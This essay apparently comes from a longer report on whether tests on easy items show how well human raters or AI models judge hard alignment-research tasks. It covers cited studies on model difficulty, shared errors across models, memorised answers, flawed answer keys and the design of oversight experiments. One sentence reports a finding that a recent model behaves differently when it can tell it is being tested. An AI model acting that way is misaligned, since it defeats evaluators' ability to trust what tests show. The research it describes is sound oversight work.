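In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) doubt that being able to read the work is enough to judge it. They argue that alignment research already depends on judgments that people often get wrong, such as how much a safety test reveals about a model's behaviour elsewhere. Training a model to satisfy human reviewers would leave in place the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to notice.

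Bowkis and colleagues also explain why training on easier tasks may not help. A developer might train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping it can then design a test that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn to predict a flawed measure. To discover this, the developer would need a reliable way to judge the new test, but they used the easier task because they didn't have one.

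They think researchers could either come to understand generalization well enough to predict when it will work or get better at evaluating the hard tasks. To study either approach, they suggest using tasks that experts can judge but other people can't, and research projects that finished after a model's training data ends. The research projects would also help with the problem of memorised answers, because the model couldn't have read their results.

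## How does checking a model on easy items differ from checking a person?

An employer that wants an AI model to choose between two database repairs could test the finished model on easy comparisons, as it would test a job applicant, rather than wait for better research on generalization. A model can take a much longer test than a person, but its score is harder to interpret. Questions that are easy for people may be hard for the model, and every copy of the model will tend to make the same mistakes.

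### Selecting, training and validating

"Easy to hard" can refer to three different activities, and each depends on its own assumption.

| Activity | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting raters | An employer tests people on easy items and admits those who score well | People who do better on easy items also do better on hard ones |
| Training a model | A developer adjusts a model using labels for easy items | What the model learns from easy items also gives right answers on hard ones |
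| Validating a model | A developer tests a finished model on easy items, then relies on it for hard ones | A model that is accurate enough on easy items is accurate enough on hard ones |

Selecting raters by their accuracy on easy items only requires that those who do better on easy items also tend to do better on hard ones. An employer who accepts the better half of its applicants gains something even if all of them struggle with hard items. Validation requires that accuracy on easy items show how accurate a rater will be on hard ones, and there is much less evidence for that. For example, online chess amateurs rarely blundered in fairly safe positions but often did in dangerous ones.

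A developer can also test several models and pick the best, but the best may still not be good enough. A model's rank on easy items may not even predict its rank on hard ones. In the simulated strategy games described earlier, the models with the best general benchmark results made the worst forecasts for the farthest dates.

A model trained on easy items can improve on hard questions and still get many of them wrong, so good training results don't validate it. Testing it on more easy items would mostly confirm that it had learned from the easy labels.

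### Easy for whom?

When an employer tests people, other people's results show which items are easy, but those results may be a poor guide to what is easy for a model. Kordi and colleagues used thousands of AI models' answers to rate the difficulty of questions, and compared these ratings with human measures such as school grade, question length and number of reasoning steps. On school science questions, every human measure, including experts' difficulty ratings, had a weak positive correlation with difficulty for models. On advanced questions in many subjects, most of the correlations were close to zero or negative.

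The strongest correlation, 0.56, was between difficulty for models and answer length in competition mathematics. The correlation between difficulty for models and the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 in grade-school arithmetic but −0.08 in competition mathematics. Difficulty was much more similar from one model to another. When Kordi and colleagues tested the Qwen3 models, which had not been used in the ratings, the models' accuracy fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest.

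These results don't show that human difficulty is irrelevant to models. Most of the human measures are only proxies, since a long question isn't necessarily one that many people get wrong. Each correlation also covers a single dataset, which restricts the range of difficulty. The competition problems, for example, all came from level 5. Over a wider range, the 7b model that Sun and colleagues trained did far better at levels 1 to 3 than at levels 4 and 5. Chess puzzles that were harder for people were also harder for language models, though the effect was smaller. Human difficulty therefore seems to be a reasonable guide to which questions a model will miss when they differ widely in difficulty, but a poor guide when they are at roughly the same level.

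Newer models have closed some of the gaps. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that players have to work out for themselves. People could solve every game, but no leading AI model scored above 1% at launch, R&D World reported. Later in 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserved its reasoning between requests, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

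A discussion of *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT time horizon* notes that Astra does poorly on some tasks that are short for people, such as sudoku, when it has to answer without writing out its reasoning. So failing an easy item is weaker evidence against a model than against a person, because a model that fails a simple sudoku might still prove a difficult theorem.

### Cheap to test, expensive to mark

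A test of 10,000 easy items would take a person more than four working weeks at one minute per item, but a developer can give the same items to many copies of a model at once. The developer can also repeat each comparison with the answers in the opposite order, and the model won't remember its first choice.

Long tests reveal rare mistakes. If a model gets one easy item in a thousand wrong, a 20-item test has a 2% chance of catching a mistake and a 3,000-item test has a 95% chance. A long test also removes most of the luck that made short tests of raters unreliable. However, it can't show whether a model has a skill that only hard items require.

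Hard items remain scarce because someone has to establish the right answers, which takes the same work whether a person or a model takes the test. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, using the preferences of experienced researchers because no answer key exists.

An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them, with four assigned to each question. They scored proposals from 1 to 5 on their own, discussed disagreements with a partner and then revised their scores. This took about 90 hours of researchers' time in total, based on the times Baig and colleagues give.

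Before the discussions, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53% of the time, barely more than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs for which one researcher, after discussion, reported strong confidence and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited each proposal to ten pairs. That left 92 pairs, about one for each hour of expert work.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

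Suppose each rater always gets one kind of question wrong, and that kind makes up 5% of the work. A majority vote of three raters with unrelated blind spots will be wrong on about 0.7% of questions, while a vote of three copies of one model will still be wrong on 5%. A model's answers vary somewhat when it is asked again, but often too little to help. When Baig and colleagues repeated the same comparisons with four recent Claude models, the probabilities moved by an average of only three to five percentage points.

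Models from different companies can share mistakes too. Baig and colleagues tested 19 models from eight developers. In 18 of the 92 pairs of proposals, both answered the same research question. The researchers and the models received the same instructions, which were to judge each proposal's quality rather than how well it answered the question.

| Judge | All 92 pairs | Same-question pairs, question shown | Same-question pairs, question hidden |
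|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 (best model) | 60% | 31% | 47% |
| Average of 19 models | 52% | 33% | 47% |
| Other researchers (estimate) | 77% | 82% | not tested |

With only 18 pairs, one model could easily score 31% by bad luck. But 16 of the 19 models scored 36% or lower when they saw the question, which would be extremely unlikely if they had been guessing independently. The models' written explanations suggest that they gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. A vote among models from different companies would probably have made the same mistake.

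One advantage of shared mistakes is that a developer can correct every copy of a model at once, whereas an employer would have to retrain each rater who had picked up the same bad habit. For example, hiding the question raised the models' average on these pairs from 33% to 47%, though that is still no better than guessing.

### Questions the model has seen before

Applicants sometimes see test questions in advance, but a model may have read much of the internet, including published tests and their answers. Suppose a model remembers the answers to half of an easy test and gets 80% of the rest right. It will score 90%, although its accuracy on new items of the same kind is only 80%. It can't have memorised correct answers to hard questions that nobody has answered yet, so the easy score will overstate its accuracy on them even if they need no extra skill.

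New or private items reduce this risk. Baig and colleagues used newly written proposals and share the dataset with safety researchers only on request. Private items become less useful if people discuss them publicly or developers train on them, just as exam questions do when former candidates pass them on.

A model may also behave differently when it can tell it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) found this with one recent model.

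### How much does a score of 60% show?

The low scores in *TASTE* are fairly good evidence that these models were not reliable judges of research proposals, but weak evidence about which model was best. Someone guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%. If 19 people guessed independently, the best would reach 60% about half the time. Fable 5 may have done better than guessing, since its score rose from 48% to 60% when it could reason for longer, but its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 70%.

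The rankings also changed with the wording of the task. In the main test, each model had to predict which option a particular researcher had preferred. Opus 5 scored 51% on that test and 62% when asked for its own judgment instead. Kimi K3 scored 59% in the main test and 66% when it was also given examples of researchers' earlier judgments. Some of these differences may be due to chance.

The estimate of 77% for people is uncertain too. It compares the chosen researcher's preferences with those implied by the scores of other researchers, who, unlike the models, had also discussed the proposals with a partner. Four proposals appeared in ten pairs each. On the 52 pairs without them, people's estimated accuracy fell to about 70%, while Fable 5 scored 62%. That eight-point gap has a standard error of about nine points, so the difference between people and the best model may be much smaller than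 in the headline figures.

Wrong labels are unlikely to explain the models' poor results. If researchers' mistakes are independent, the calculation used earlier for OpenAI's summary project implies that a key with 77% agreement is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score 87%, and a model that scored 60% would actually be right about 64% of the time. Fable 5 also scored only 64% on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' comparisons supported the key. But one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences, so the key partly reflects one person's taste. Calculations based on agreement also can't detect mistaken tastes that researchers share.

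One reader of *TASTE* objected on the forum LessWrong that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had enough time or help. The reader estimated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and said that Fable 5 used little reasoning and couldn't search the web. Both might do better under realistic conditions, which could change the comparison in either direction.

*TastyBench*, an earlier test, used citations instead of researchers' opinions. It asked models to predict which papers would gain citations faster, and leading models did badly at that too. Its authors suspect that citations are a flawed measure of good research, but the result makes it harder to attribute the low scores in *TASTE* to the preferences of ten researchers.

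### Strong at mathematics, weak at judgment

Models' results on checkable mathematics look very different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark. Astra is newer than the models Baig and colleagues tested, so progress between models could explain part of the difference.

Some evidence suggests a similar contrast within the same models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met its standard for an employee, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of general capabilities. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but often struggles to work out what the user wanted. This is one commentator's assessment rather than a measurement,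 but it describes a weakness that a mathematics test could miss.

The contrast may come from how models are trained. Baig and colleagues note that most efforts to automate research have focused on fields with clear measures of success, such as mathematics and software. In those fields, developers can automatically reward a model for correct answers, so they can train it on far more examples. Gold items are also easiest to write in those fields, so a developer who validates a model only on checkable items may be testing it on exactly what its training improved most. The model's accuracy on those items would then overstate its accuracy on its actual work, even if some of the items are harder than anything in that work.

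### Better tests, shorter experience

One reason to rely on tests of models is that a developer has more control over a model than an employer has over a rater. A developer can keep using the same version of a model that passed the test, whereas a rater may get tired, lose interest or start using a chatbot. The developer can also change one detail at a time, as Baig and colleagues did when they hid the research question, and see how every answer changes. If thousands of hard items with reliable answers exist, a developer can measure a model's accuracy on them much more precisely than an employer could measure a person's.

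Where such items don't exist, the employer has to rely on past evidence of how scores on easy and hard items correlate. For people, that evidence includes decades of research on examinations, hiring, chess and medicine. The correlations vary, but people learn in broadly similar ways, so results from one group are at least a starting point for another. We have no good reason to assume the same correlations hold for a model, which learns from more text than anyone could read and may get extra training on whatever developers can mark automatically.

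Researchers can collect the equivalent evidence about models, and some of it carries over, as the Qwen3 results showed. But it can go out of date quickly. Someone who had studied the first results on ARC-AGI-3 would have badly underestimated a model released later the same year. Even a single model's score depends on the software around it. Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, so an employer who tests a model in one set-up can't assume that the score still applies in a different one.

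## How can an organisation find out whether its own test works on hard items?

An organisation can give its test to a group of applicants, have both those who pass and those who fail answer some hard items, and compare their answers with a key the applicants can't see. About 160 raters are enough for a useful study. Getting the answer key is usually harder than getting the raters.

Researchers studying how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves already run experiments like this. In a design called sandwiching, non-experts answer hard questions with an AI model's help, and experts check the results only at the end. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tried a simple version in which an existing answer key replaced the experts. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026), the expert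 only judges the finished document. An employer can use this design and add an entrance test.

### Running the study

The employer first decides which hard items matter. A random sample of last month's technical comparisons is better than a hand-picked set, because people who pick items tend to leave out the awkward ones. The employer should also decide what counts as a right answer before anyone takes the test. For the database question, the right answer might be the repair that stops records from disappearing.

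The answers then have to come from a source other than the raters and any AI they might consult. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts scored teaching videos, first alone and then with access to an AI's scores. A researcher decided the correct scores after reading both the experts' ratings and the AI's comments, so an expert who copied the AI could have looked more accurate than they were. To guard against this, the study also compared the results with an average of the ratings the experts gave before seeing the AI's.

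Next, the employer admits some raters regardless of their scores, to avoid range restriction. If admitting everyone costs too much, it can admit a random fifth of those who fail and count each of them five times in the analysis. It doesn't have to use the labels from raters who failed for anything else.

Treating rejected applicants as failures would make almost any test look good. MATS, a fellowship for AI safety researchers, checked its own selection process in *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* and found that most of its main score's apparent predictive power came from the cutoff, because mentors ranked almost nobody who fell below it. Among applicants who reached the mentors, a ranked applicant had a higher score than an unranked one in about 68% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance.

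The employer also needs a measure of success that reflects accuracy. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that mentors ranked 47% of applicants with the top grade on a test of research judgment, but only 12% of those graded below expectations. But a mentor's ranking is still an opinion about an applicant. MATS's *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* found that in an earlier cohort, a coding test predicted mentors' rankings but not their later evaluations of fellows' performance. Range restriction may explain part of that difference.

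Once the employer has scores on the hard items, it correlates them with the test scores and corrects for unreliability in the hard-item scores. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) shows why the correction matters. In the study, 192 online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on law, medicine and the invented language Lojban, with help from an AI model, and then took four short reasoning tests. Accuracy on the questions correlated at 0.25 with numeracy and 0.15 with skill at syllogisms, and was not significantly related to scores on the other two tests.

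Four questions measure a person's accuracy very poorly. If participants' long-run accuracies had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the four-question scores would have a reliability of about 0.17. The numeracy test's correlation of 0.25 with those scores would then imply a correlation of about 0.61 with long-run accuracy (0.25 / √0.17). That standard deviation is a guess, so an employer should estimate reliability from its own data by comparing raters' scores on two halves of the hard items. The accuracy scores also partly measured willingness to trust the AI. The AI's initial answers were right on three of each person's four questions, so someone who always adopted them would have scored 75%, slightly above the participants' average of 71%.

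Finally, the employer should report how much the test improves accuracy. In the three-ability example, the correlation was 0.44 but the gain was only 2.5 points. If the answer key for two-choice items is wrong on a random tenth of them, the measured gain will be 2 points.

The employer should choose the pass mark using one set of hard items and measure the gain on another. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked 25 researchers to predict which of two research ideas had worked better in published experiments. Five people judged each topic, which had about nine pairs of ideas. The best person on each topic averaged 60%, but that person was chosen by their score on those same pairs. If all five had guessed by tossing a coin, the best of them would have averaged about 69%, so the 60% is no evidence that any of the researchers had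 skill.

### How many raters and how many items?

The number of raters needed to detect a correlation r is approximately

n = ((z₁ + z₂) / arctanh(r))² + 3

where arctanh(r) is ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)). For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, z₁ is 1.96, and for an 80% chance of detecting the correlation, z₂ is 0.84. If r is 0.3, the formula gives (2.80 / 0.310)² + 3, or about 85 raters. If r is 0.22, as in the case where hard items depended on knowledge of databases, it gives about 160.

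These sample sizes are only large enough to distinguish the correlation from zero. If 160 raters produce a correlation of 0.22, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.36. To distinguish 0.22 from the 0.44 expected when one ability determines accuracy on all items, the employer replaces arctanh(r) in the formula with arctanh(0.44) − arctanh(0.22), which gives about 130 raters.

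Testing more raters on fewer items can save money. In the three-ability example, the employer could detect the relationship with either 38 raters judging 100 hard items each or 77 raters judging 25 each. The second plan needs about half as many judgments and a quarter as many expert answers, but 25 items may represent the job less well. It also gives an imprecise estimate of the gain, with a plausible range of about 0.5 to 4.5 points, compared with about 1.5 to 3.5 for 160 raters judging 100 items each.

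It is sensible to recruit more people than the formula requires. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) sought 256 hours of rating per experiment but got an average of 185, because only about 80 raters were active in each group.

### Four sources of hard answers

| Source | Main cost | How the answers can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Specialists' time on every item | Experts disagree or share a mistake |
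| Questions that resolve later | Waiting, or running the experiment | The outcome reflects luck or only part of what matters |
| Problems built backwards from a solution | Writing and checking the problems | The problems don't resemble the job |
| Planted or later-discovered flaws | Making flaws subtle, or searching old records | Planted flaws are unrealistic, and others remain undiscovered |

Expert answers can be slow to collect and still be unreliable. In *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025), doctors with internet access spent a median of 29 minutes per question on 319 medical questions. Two doctors answered each question, and on 97 questions neither chose the official answer. The questions may have been too difficult, the answer key may have been wrong, or the mostly British doctors may have followed different standards from the American exam. The researchers had also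 selected questions that an AI model mostly got wrong according to the key, which would tend to pick out mistakes in the key as well as difficult questions.

Physics questions written by experts had similar problems. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists check two such sets. They dropped 86 of 202 questions from one and repaired or dropped 30 of 50 in the other. In the larger set, they checked only questions that one AI model had failed on every attempt, so they would have missed any wrong answer in the key that the model also gave. An employer that rechecks only the items its best raters miss will likewise make those raters look too good. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses statistical patterns in the responses to pick out suspicious items for experts to check, but experts also need to check a random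 sample of the other items.

Discussion and filtering can make a panel more consistent. But in *TASTE*, agreement was still only 68% before Baig and colleagues dropped pairs with similar scores, which helped raise it to 77%. The dropped pairs were probably the hardest to compare, so the answer key became more reliable partly because the remaining pairs were easier.

Even a specialist who doesn't know the right answer may be able to rule out a wrong one. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) uses such judgments to evaluate AI models without a full answer key. The same idea works for raters. Suppose each item is a database fault with four possible causes, and specialists rule out one of the three wrong causes at random. A rater who is wrong will choose the excluded cause a third of the time, so a rater who chooses it on 10% of items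 is wrong on about 30%.

An organisation can check answers to hard items against outcomes, which don't depend on experts' opinions. The employer could apply each database repair to a separate copy of the system, put both copies under heavy load and count the missing records in each. Testing outcomes takes a lot of time and computing when the work is less tangible. For *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) spent about 30 hours building each of eight tasks that score researchers on the results of their experiments, and each attempt could use 40 hours on a specialised processor.

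Wen and colleagues saved money by using experiments that others had already published. They paid students $5 to check each item, deducted $3 for a mistake and gave $3 to whoever found it. The rate of wrong labels fell from 11% in the first round of cross-checking to 2.5% in the fourth. Raters may have already seen published results, so the researchers discarded three of 225 predictions because the experts had read about both ideas. An outcome can also be a poor measure of quality. *Proof of Time* (2026) tests predictions about later events such as awards, and calls itself only "semi-verifiable" because such events don't directly show how good an idea was.

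The employer could build a problem backwards by taking a healthy database, breaking it in a known way and asking raters to choose the repair. *FindTheFlaws* used this approach for Lojban. One program generated a grammatical sentence, another confirmed that it was grammatical, and raters had to distinguish it from a scrambled copy. Still, one of two expert reviewers objected to 18 of the 48 questions because the supposedly correct sentences broke a rule that Lojban speakers dispute. Artificial database faults would probably have clearer answers, but each might have only one cause, whereas real faults can have several.

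An organisation that plants flaws in good work knows where they are. Recchia and colleagues had an AI model insert bugs into programs and kept only the programs that then failed their original tests. For science questions, experts revised 165 of 198 draft flawed solutions, mostly to make the mistakes harder to spot. Four of the worked solutions to theorems still reached the right answer after the researchers planted errors in them.

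Flaws that came to light later, such as repairs that failed months after engineers approved them, are more realistic. But some repairs that seem to have worked may have flaws nobody has noticed. Whichever kind the employer uses, flaws should be about as common in the test as they are on the job, because radiologists missed far more cancers when cancers were rare.

### A ladder of difficulty

Reliable answers to hard items are expensive to obtain, so an employer may want to know how hard items can get before an easy entrance test stops predicting raters' accuracy. The employer can group gold items by difficulty, from questions most beginners can answer to ones that usually only database engineers get right. At each level, it can check whether raters who did better on the entrance test are still more accurate.

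The table shows what would happen in the three-ability example if raters had to answer at least 19 of 20 easy items correctly to pass. The employer has answers for the first three steps but not for the fourth.

| Step | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (difficulty −1) | 88.3% | 81.1% | 7.2 |
| 2 (difficulty 0) | 78.2% | 69.8% | 8.4 |
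| 3 (difficulty 1) | 67.0% | 60.3% | 6.7 |
| 4, if the same ability still matters | 58.4% | 54.5% | 3.9 |
| 4, if the items mislead stronger raters | 31% | 42% | −11 |

With 160 raters and 25 items per step, each gap has a standard error of about two points, so the employer could be fairly sure that the order holds on the first three steps. If the order did not hold at the third step, the employer could use items from that step as its entrance test for similar work.

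The results from the first three steps are the same under both versions of the fourth, so adding more items to those steps would make the results more precise but wouldn't help the employer choose between the versions. Three successful steps are some reason to expect a fourth, especially if it requires no new knowledge or method, but the employer would still be assuming that the order holds beyond the last step checked.

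Ansh, in *Scalable Oversight and Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, suggests testing AI models on subjects that are as hard as the real task but easier to check. Cryptography, for example, might stand in for AI safety research. An employer could similarly test raters on hard network faults with known causes. It would then have to assume that skill carries over from networks to databases, rather than from easy items to hard ones.

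### Better raters or more raters?

Once the employer knows the gain, it can compare the test with spending the money on more labels. Suppose recruiting an applicant costs $5, testing one costs another $5, and each rater labels 100 hard items at $1 each. The employer has to test about 1.6 applicants for each one who passes, which adds about $11 to the cost of each admitted rater, or $18 for each applicant it rejects. If raters make mistakes independently, the options compare as follows:

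| Plan | Accuracy | Extra cost per 100 items | Cost per extra correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One untested rater | 64.5% | | |
| One tested rater | 67.0% | $11 | $4 |
| Three untested raters voting | 71.1% | $210 | $32 |
| Three tested raters voting | 74.6% | $243 | $24 |

If each extra correct answer is worth $20 to the employer, the test is worthwhile but voting isn't. At $40, the employer should do both, since moving from one tested rater to three costs about $31 per extra correct answer. The test loses its advantage if raters do little work. If each rater labelled only ten items, testing and voting would both cost roughly $45 per extra correct answer.

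Voting can be useless when raters make the same mistakes. Suppose raters are right 90% of the time on half of the items but 39% of the time on the rest, where the wrong answer looks more convincing. A single rater averages 64.5%. A majority vote of three raters averages only 65.5%, so each extra correct answer costs about $210. A vote of seven averages 63.4%, which is worse than a single rater, because a larger vote more often picks the convincing wrong answer.

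How much voting helps varies. In the experiment by Bowman and colleagues, four people working without AI averaged 57% on specialised exam questions, and a vote weighted by their confidence raised this to 66%. On questions about a story they had no time to read in full, voting raised accuracy only from 49% to 50%. The researchers had excluded one unusually strong person from each group of five because the study needed people who lacked the relevant skill. Those two people scored 84% and 89%. The researchers couldn't rule out cheating, but if the scores were genuine, finding one such rater would help much more than hiring three more ordinary ones.

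In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), non-experts judged scientific claims after reading a debate between two copies of an AI model. Individuals were right 61.3% of the time, and the votes of groups of three were right 62.5% of the time. If group members' errors had been independent, the votes should have been right about 67% of the time, but the percentages imply only 72 groups, so chance could explain the shortfall.

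Voting didn't make Wen's experts more accurate. The majority vote of five experts was right on 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75% of the time, compared with the 69% expected if each had tossed a coin, so they seem to have shared some tendencies that didn't improve their accuracy.

An employer can check for shared errors without another study by drawing random groups of three from the raters who judged the same hard items and comparing each group's majority vote with the key. If the majority votes are barely more accurate than individual raters, the employer should spend its money on finding better raters or paying specialists.
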